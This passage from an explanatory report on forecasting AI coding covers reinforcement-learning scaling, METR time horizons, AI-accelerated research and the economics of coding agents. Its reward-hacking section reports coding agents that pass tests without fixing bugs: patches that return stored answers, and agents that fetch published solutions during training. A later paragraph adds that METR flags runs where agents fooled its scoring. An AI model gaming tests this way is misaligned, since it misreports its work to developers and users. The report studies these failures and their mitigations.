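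The algorithm then changes the parameters to make the model more likely to write the tokens of the successful program and slightly less likely to write those of the others. One update might raise the chance of a correct program from 25% to 26%. The loop repeats with new attempts, over thousands of tasks. A coding agent's attempt also includes the commands it ran and the files it read, so training can improve how it searches a codebase as well as what it writes.

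Because the average is subtracted, every number in the last column is zero if all four programs pass or all four fail, and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a task once in a thousand tries on average, it has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can already solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring the returns. The share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve:

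R(C) = R0 + (M - R0) / (1 + (H/C)^s)

C is the computing used for reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting success rate, and M is the ceiling. H is the amount of computing that achieves half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, twice H achieves two-thirds of the gain, and four times H achieves 80%. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

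The ceiling depends on the model and training method, so it doesn't limit AI in general. More precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model outperformed the smaller one after a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments used mathematics problems, though a run that combined mathematics and code followed similar curves.

The predictions are less reliable for skills outside the training set. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves to two training runs and then nearly doubled the computing. The curves usually predicted mathematics scores well but were less dependable for coding and planning, even though one run included coding problems.

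### Many attempts at the same task

Computing can also help after training, when somebody uses the model. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 - (1 - p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a correct program, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this calculation depends almost entirely on assuming that the attempts are independent and that somebody can recognize a correct program.

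Attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason. If a model succeeds 20% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half, its average success rate is 10%, but 20 attempts solve only 49% of the tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, found that a model solved 15.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, 20 attempts would have solved 97%.

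Even 56% is useful only if the system can pick out the correct programs. One method is to take the most common answer, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that this fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong, however many attempts it makes. Another is to have a second model score the candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that both methods level off well below the share of tasks in which at least one attempt is correct.

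Tests are usually better, but mistakes in them limit how much extra attempts can help. If p is again 0.1, and the tests pass every correct program and also 10% of the wrong ones, twenty attempts produce, on average, 2 correct programs that pass and 1.8 wrong ones. Choosing at random among the programs that pass gives a correct one about 52% of the time, compared with 88% for perfect tests. More attempts cannot raise this above 53%, because the wrong programs that pass increase in proportion to the correct ones.

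Agents often do better by learning from earlier attempts than by starting afresh. *EdgeBench* found that one continuous run outperformed independent restarts. Average scores across all its tasks rose with working time along an S-curve like the one for reinforcement learning, and the pattern held for up to 72 hours in a smaller set of tasks. Scores on individual tasks rose much less regularly, with long periods of no progress and sudden jumps. These findings, like the benchmark's other results, apply to work with plentiful feedback.

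Training can partly replace repeated attempts. If reinforcement learning raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.1 to 0.88, one attempt succeeds about as often as twenty did before. But training may do this by making the model favor a few methods. In most of the comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, training made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first try but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a task one model had rarely solved, training raised that model's first-try success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

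Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new methods or only makes them use familiar ones more often. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question before and after training, and 12.7% of the later answers used an approach that had not appeared in the earlier 16. This doesn't settle the question, because the original model might have used those approaches if given more tries, and the study used small models and short training runs. The distinction matters less for forecasting than it seems, because a company would be happy with an agent that used only known methods but used them reliably.

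### Passing the tests without doing the job

Both tests in the date example use only dates from 2026. A program that compares months and days but ignores years would pass them, and so would one that simply stored the two expected answers. The training algorithm would reward either program as much as the correct one.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how common such gaps are. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, an AI model tried to write a patch that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem, and a program compared the patch's behavior with that of the developers' fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so tests that are good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor.

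Those models had been instructed to fool the tests. To see what happens without such instructions, Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for an open coding agent. All of them differed from the reference fix. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, and two further AI reviews gave broadly similar results, but no human checked them. One patch checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a table. But a few wrong rewards may do little harm. Rajan cites an experiment with short Python problems in which leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points.

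Cheating can become much more frequent when training rewards it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) studied this while training Alibaba's models. Agents sometimes searched for the published solution instead of fixing the bug. Runs that retrieved one passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so training would encourage more searching. The team added an AI judge to remove badly specified tasks and a monitor to catch suspicious behavior. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

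So developers can fix much of the problem, and doing so makes the models better at the real task. But the Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, because stronger models find new gaps in it. If that is right, progress requires both more chips and continual work on the tests, though AI can do some of that work.

### What tests leave out

A program can pass perfect tests and still be hard to change later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed parts of existing programs, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the same tests as the human code. An agent then had to make a further change, starting from either the human version or the agent-written one.

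The agents usually did worse when they built on agent code than on human code. In the worst case, the model GLM 4.7 completed 45.2% of the changes to human code and 32.0% of the same changes to its own code. But in 4 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents did as well or better with agent code. All the models tested have since been surpassed. Standard measures such as code complexity mostly failed to explain the gap, and small differences in how programs checked their inputs and handled errors explained more of it.

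This makes maintainability hard to reward. A developer could turn the experiment into a reward by giving an agent credit only if a later change to its code succeeds. That would measure maintainability, but every attempt would need at least one more task, and some design mistakes appear only after many changes. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) notes that pass rates can remain stable while the underlying code becomes harder to extend.

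Longer tasks require more agent time for each reward. Sixteen attempts at a 12-hour task take 192 hours of agent time, enough for 720 groups of sixteen attempts at a one-minute task. A reward given only at the end also provides little information about which of the thousands of steps were mistakes. Training on longer work can still be worthwhile. When Khatri and colleagues let a model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling.

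Deciding what to reward is the greater difficulty. The description of a long project leaves many details unspecified, and the Qwen Team calls even building an accurate checker for such work an open problem. The team instead uses an AI agent to compare the finished code with the description. Training on projects that this agent rated highly worked better than training on a random selection, which is encouraging, but the agent's ratings are still far less reliable than a good test.

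### Does the skill carry over to work that tests can't check?

This would matter little if training on checkable tasks also improved judgment. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training for small models. In one, a program checked answers to mathematics problems. In the other, a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences, scored replies in open-ended conversations. Both runs used the same number of prompts.

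Training on mathematics raised the main model's score on short programming problems from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training included almost no programming. It helped less with open-ended conversation. An AI judge originally preferred the model's replies to a standard set 4.3% of the time, which rose to 29.9% after mathematics training and 61.2% after conversation training. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 30.3%, so more of the same training did not close the gap.

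Surprisingly, conversation training raised the programming score almost as much, to 82.3%. This suggests that developers don't have to choose between correctness and judgment. However, conversational skill is a poor substitute for skill in software design, and the programming problems were short. Cheng and colleagues also found that transfer is unpredictable. When two models were trained on the same mathematics problems, one often got better at another kind of task while the other got worse.

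Developers can also train directly on human judgment. Besides the experts' criteria discussed earlier, they can use how users respond to an agent's work, such as whether they accept a change or complain about it. Training on such feedback raised the Qwen Team's score on a private coding benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. Users know what they wanted, but they may not notice a security flaw or a design that will cause trouble later. Reward models have a similar weakness, since a model can learn to produce work that they score highly even when it is flawed.

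### Which milestones this makes likely

Programming contests suit this mechanism because their automatic scoring is hard to fool, so more computing was likely to produce a contest-winning AI even if its judgment did not improve.

Additional computing should make agents much better at tasks with thorough tests, such as fixing reproducible bugs or speeding up slow programs. An automated coder at a company without human engineers would also have to interpret vague requests, keep its code maintainable and notice when a test is wrong. For agents to learn these skills, developers need either to get more of what agents learn on checkable tasks to carry over, or to find rewards that capture human judgment at a reasonable cost. Early results make both look achievable, but no scaling law predicts how much computing they will take.

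Cost also matters for a superhuman coder. A system that makes twenty attempts at each task costs about twenty times as much to run as one that succeeds the first time, so repeated attempts can't by themselves produce something much cheaper than an engineer. Either training has to make the model succeed in far fewer attempts, or the price of running it has to fall.

Replacing programmers throughout the economy would be harder still, because many companies lack clear requirements and reliable tests, and more computing doesn't supply them.

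## How far can the measured trend be extended?

Since no scaling law predicts when AI could replace a company's programmers, forecasters often extrapolate from measured performance. The measurements they use most come from METR, which estimates how long a programming task can take a human before an AI agent fails at it more often than not. That length grew from a few minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in early 2026. At recent rates, it could reach a month of work within about a year. But the estimates are least reliable for long tasks, and records of real work inside AI companies show much shorter lengths.

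### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. METR starts with a set of tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of these tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

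A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). One very slow person affects this mean less than they would affect an ordinary average.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

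P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people t hours, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which in this example would be one hour.

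The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that an agent always solves with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore have solved only about two-thirds of these tasks, even with a perfect way to recognize a correct solution.

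### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The first four estimates in the table come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
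| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added by METR in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unreliable at this length |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that discourages extreme values when fitting the curve. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures in the table are somewhat too high. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress on the trend.

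Noise is a bigger problem. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails at enough of the hard tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. The estimate of its horizon therefore ranges from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings. Lee points out that this makes it impossible to know whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

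Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at the upper edge of METR's range, so the figure is a lower bound. METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people much longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

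### From 16 hours to a working month

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. The number of doublings from 16 hours to 167 is:

log2(167/16) ≈ 3.4

How long that takes depends on the doubling time, which in METR's data varies with the models included. The horizon doubled about every 196 days across all models since 2019, every 131 days across those since 2023, and every 89 days across those since 2024.

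| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | From 16 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in January 2027 at the fastest rate, May 2027 at the middle rate, and January 2028 at the slowest. Even January 2028 is soon by the standards of most technologies discussed earlier.

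The fastest rate is estimated from the fewest models and is sensitive to the choice of tasks. With METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same.

The trend since 2024 may also include some unusually easy progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks with a method that doesn't assume each doubling of human time is an equally large step for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

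OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so the trend since 2024 begins inside this easy stretch. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoids it, because that model's horizon of one hour was already past 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. That is an increase of 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days. This estimate rests on two models with wide intervals, but it suggests that progress stayed fast on harder tasks. Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes, though this can't show what happens beyond the longest tasks METR had.

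Recent experience gives some reason to take the faster rates seriously. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher who had since joined METR looked back at forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January. By February, the software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

METR also compared exponential and linear curves with a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. On models released up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR considers an S-shaped curve a poor choice too, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. METR acknowledges that small differences in early data can imply very different ceilings for such a curve.

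### Doubts about the long tasks

The extrapolation starts from the part of the data with the fewest tasks. In January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. If people needed half as long as estimated, the horizon at that end would also be half as long, and reaching one working month would take one more doubling.

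METR says its timings probably overestimate how long a professional would take, because its contractors, like new hires or freelancers, know so little about a task when they start. An engineer who had worked on the same code for years might need much less time. If that engineer were ten times as fast, which some forecasters consider possible, a task that takes METR's contractors 16 hours would take the engineer about an hour and a half. Reaching a month of the engineer's work would then require 3.3 more doublings than reaching a month of the contractors' work, which would add 13 months at a four-month doubling time.

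The 50% standard is also lenient for an employer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Starting from four hours adds two doublings, which delays a horizon of one working month by six months at the fastest growth rate and 13 months at the slowest. METR has found similar growth rates at 50% and 80%, and if that continues, the delay will stay about the same.

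The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. A ratio of four between the two horizons implies that b is about 1, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only ten minutes. That figure is only what the formula implies, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, and broken tasks would distort the results.

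The way cheating is scored can also change the result, because there are so few long tasks. METR flags runs in which an agent may have fooled the scoring program, and several people review those runs and correct the scores. Suppose an agent passes 16 of the 31 long tasks, three of them by cheating. Its success rate is 52% if those three count as successes and 42% if they count as failures. If b is 1 and only these tasks determine the curve, the stricter scoring shortens the horizon by about a third. In June 2026, the treatment of cheating affected the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR did not consider its figures for that model robust.

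### Tidy tasks and real work

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks don't resemble most programming jobs. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measurements therefore indicate almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences. Programs score all the tasks, so the tasks require little judgment about what counts as a good solution. None of them involves coordinating or competing with others, few require using a scarce resource economically, and very few penalize mistakes.

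METR agrees that these differences matter, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge their work as a whole. But Witkin's conclusion goes too far. If agents' horizons on messy tasks are shorter by a constant factor, they still double at the same rate and only reach a given length later. The trend fails as a forecast of real work only if that factor keeps growing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in fields such as self-driving and computer use, with very different absolute horizons, though the data for many of those fields were less reliable than those for software.

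Naam compared estimates derived from benchmarks with data on the tasks that AI agents do inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, he puts the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

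The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours.

METR's type of curve gives a rough idea of what these percentages imply. If each group's tasks are treated as having the length at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the March curve through the two points has a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The October horizons are about 2 hours 13 minutes and 16 minutes. On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew at a rate that doubles it every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon barely rose, which suggests that agents remained unreliable at short tasks even as they became much better at long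 ones.

The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they extend the curve well below the two-hour tasks. If the October 2026 success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. The close match with Naam's adjusted figure of 16 minutes is therefore partly luck. The 50% estimate is less sensitive. If it kept doubling every five months, it would reach a working month around the spring of 2029.

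Unlike METR's tasks, OpenAI's were not a fixed set. Researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. The results also varied widely by kind of work, and programming was among the weaker areas despite its high benchmark scores. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that from August to October they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks involving research infrastructure.

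Results from METR's newest tasks support the same conclusion. In one task, models had to design a new test of AI abilities, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Neither task is programming, but a company without human engineers would need agents that could decide what to test and recognize a bad argument for a design.

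OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The definition of an automated coder uses a similar choice, but there the company would give up all its engineers. The survey is weak evidence because the trade was hypothetical, and the question covered whole teams, not only engineers. Still, 40% is a large share of a team to give up for a tool, though well short of the whole team.

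### Does AI speed up its own improvement?

All the extrapolations so far assume a constant rate of progress. Progress in programming could speed up because better programming AI helps researchers develop the next AI. If the effect is strong, doubling times will shrink and the dates in the table will be too late.

AI companies report that AI already does much of their work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. As mentioned earlier, this share is a poor measure of how much faster people work. In September, Anthropic published a more demanding measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure depends on how well they judge who led a piece of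 work.

In September, OpenAI similarly claimed in the first edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It cautioned that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments.

The most thorough outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated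 a twofold speed-up overall, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of this speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors).

A 1.9-fold speed-up would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months if it applied directly to the time horizon. The horizon would then grow from 16 hours to a working month in about seven months instead of 13.5. But the recent doubling times may already include some of this speed-up, because they come partly from models that researchers developed with the help of AI. If so, applying the full 1.9-fold speed-up would count that part twice.

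The evidence that models improved faster is stronger than the evidence that AI was the reason. METR was confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute had not sped up. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

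In METR's informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed, so self-reports like these deserve little weight.

Naam attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic catching up with other leading companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it. Progress at other companies also looks steadier. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own index, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's, though TechRadar notes that the two indexes use different benchmarks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi replies that the acceleration is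 clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

METR's finding surprised some well-informed people. Zvi writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Strong feedback is more plausible because forecasters were too cautious, but this doesn't replace the redacted evidence.

### Why research speeds up less than coding

Even a superhuman coder would not make research faster by the same factor as coding. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

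speed-up = 1 / ((1 - f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it became. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent on coding. If coding becomes 50 times as fast, it takes one day and the whole project takes 51, so the project goes only 1.96 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the other 50 days would remain, so the project could go at most twice as fast.

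The same formula helps interpret the companies' figures. If Claude instantly did the 26% of research that it leads, and AI helped with nothing else, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The twofold speed-up that METR estimates would therefore also require AI to save time on work that people lead. Employees' claim to be 12 times as productive is compatible with a twofold speed-up if it applies to about 55% of the work that determines how fast research goes. These comparisons are rough because a share of work is not the same as a share of time.

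Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but they can change their methods when code becomes easy to produce, for example by running more experiments at once or building better analysis tools. The share of work that AI speeds up, f, can also grow. If AI could do 90% of the work 50 times as fast, including choosing experiments and interpreting results, research would go about 8.5 times as fast. So the effect of a superhuman coder depends more on how much of the remaining research isn't coding than on whether it codes 30 or 300 times as fast as a person.

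Much of that remainder is waiting for experiments, which need computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labor, which raises total research effort, but by less if scarce chips limit experiments. More effort then produces more capable AI, but by less if the remaining discoveries are harder to make. The loop speeds up only if the gain remains after all these stages.

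Suppose an improvement in AI doubles the available research labor, and half of research time depends on labor. By Amdahl's law, research goes 1.33 times as fast. If the next improvement of the same size requires 50% more research, it takes 1.5/1.33, or about 1.13, times as long as the last one, and progress slows. If 90% of research time depends on labor, research goes 1.82 times as fast, and the next improvement takes 0.83 times as long. If the same happened in every round, progress would keep accelerating.

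Davidson thinks METR's report makes the first stage look much stronger than he had believed. A speed-up of about two times without a serious shortage of computing also rules out the view that such shortages prevent any large gain. But he considers it plausible that shortages become important somewhat later, and the evidence from Anthropic can't exclude this. METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

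A separate METR study measured how much AI agents can contribute to a research problem without human help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500, for each 1% reduction in training time. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each per run to improve an already highly optimized program. Two made real gains, about 1% for GPT-5.5 and about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The apparent improvements from the earlier GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

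METR calculated the budget at which people and AI would achieve the same improvement, and got between $0 and $3,300 depending on the model. AI was better value than people only below that budget. The contest has a clear numerical goal, which should suit AI, but the easy improvements had already been made. Stronger models have come out since, so these amounts are probably out of date. But they show that agents could be cheaper than people at finding a first small improvement and still be worse value for a longer research effort.

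## Are the economic rewards large enough to ensure the investment?

Progress in programming AI will continue only if someone keeps paying for chips, data and researchers. Companies have reason to do so because programmers are expensive, and a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. AI companies also write a great deal of software, so a better programming system would benefit them even if they never sold it. These rewards make it very likely that someone would pay for an automated coder in one laboratory if it were feasible. It is less certain that replacing programmers everywhere would be profitable.

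### The wages at stake

According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, software developers held 1,717,800 American jobs in 2025, and their median wage that May was $135,980. Multiplying the two gives a rough annual wage bill:

1,717,800 × $135,980 ≈ $234 billion

The mean wage is better for this purpose because it gives high salaries their full weight. OfficeBlues' *Software Developers*, an unofficial copy of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2025 survey, lists 1,687,890 developers with a mean wage of $148,100, for a total of $250 billion in wages. Software testers add about $20 billion. The bureau counts "computer programmers" separately, and the 121,200 jobs listed in its *Computer Programmers* add another $12 billion.

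These sums leave out benefits, office costs and every other country, but they include pay for work that an automated coder might not do, such as finding out what customers need. The bureau projects that developer jobs will grow by 10% from 2025 to 2035, partly because of demand for AI software.

### What customers already pay

In February 2026 Anthropic said its coding agent, Claude Code, had a run rate of over $2.5 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026). A run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. According to Rework, a business software site, the consultancy Gartner estimated that companies were buying coding agents at a rate of about $10 billion a year in April 2026. That is 4% of American developers' wages, and a smaller share of developers' wages worldwide.

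Anthropic published much fuller accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*), and was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, so only part of this revenue comes from programming.

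| Item | Amount per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of U.S. software developers, May 2025 | $250 billion | Official survey figures, multiplied |
| Coding agents for companies, April 2026 | About $10 billion | Consultancy's estimate |
| Claude Code, February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | Company's run rate |
| All Anthropic products, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | Quarterly revenue multiplied by four |
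| Anthropic's agreements for computing, chips and data centers | Up to $81 billion | Newspaper's tally, averaged over ten years |

The third-quarter figure comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile on an investment research site, which cites the filing. Companies don't usually have quarterly results audited. Revenue grew 47% that quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. Sacra's own estimate of an $80 billion run rate in October is less reliable than the filing. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes its figures look larger than those of competitors that report net revenue. Gross revenue includes the share that goes to companies reselling its models.

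The last row shows how much Anthropic may spend in anticipation of further growth. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Some are conditional, so Anthropic may spend less. The maximum averages $80.7 billion a year, nearly a third of American developers' annual wages. Other companies are raising large sums too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and that SpaceX has a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

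### How much of the value developers keep

A technology can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to society and still earn its developers much less. Suppose AI took over half the work of American software developers, and competition pushed the price of that half from the $125 billion a year employers now pay to a tenth of that. Employers would save $112.5 billion a year, while AI companies would receive $12.5 billion, about 15% of the average annual spending in the last row of the table. Revenue would be higher if cheap software led people to order much more of it. Ten times as much work at the same price would bring in $125 billion.

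Competition has already cut prices sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median listed price for AI models fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. A developer with a clearly better system can charge more, but perhaps not for long. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by a few months to a year.

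Rising sales are a poor sign that an AI business can pay for itself if it sells its services for less than it costs to run the models. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) claims that AI companies do this to win customers, but Anthropic as a whole doesn't seem to. Even with the training of new models included, computing and infrastructure cost it 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, so customers paid more than it cost to serve them.

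Anthropic also made its first quarterly operating profit that spring, close to $1 billion, although it had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. Its net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of whether selling AI is profitable, because about $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. The charge arose mainly because the company's rising value made its investors' convertible notes more valuable.

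### An assistant or a replacement

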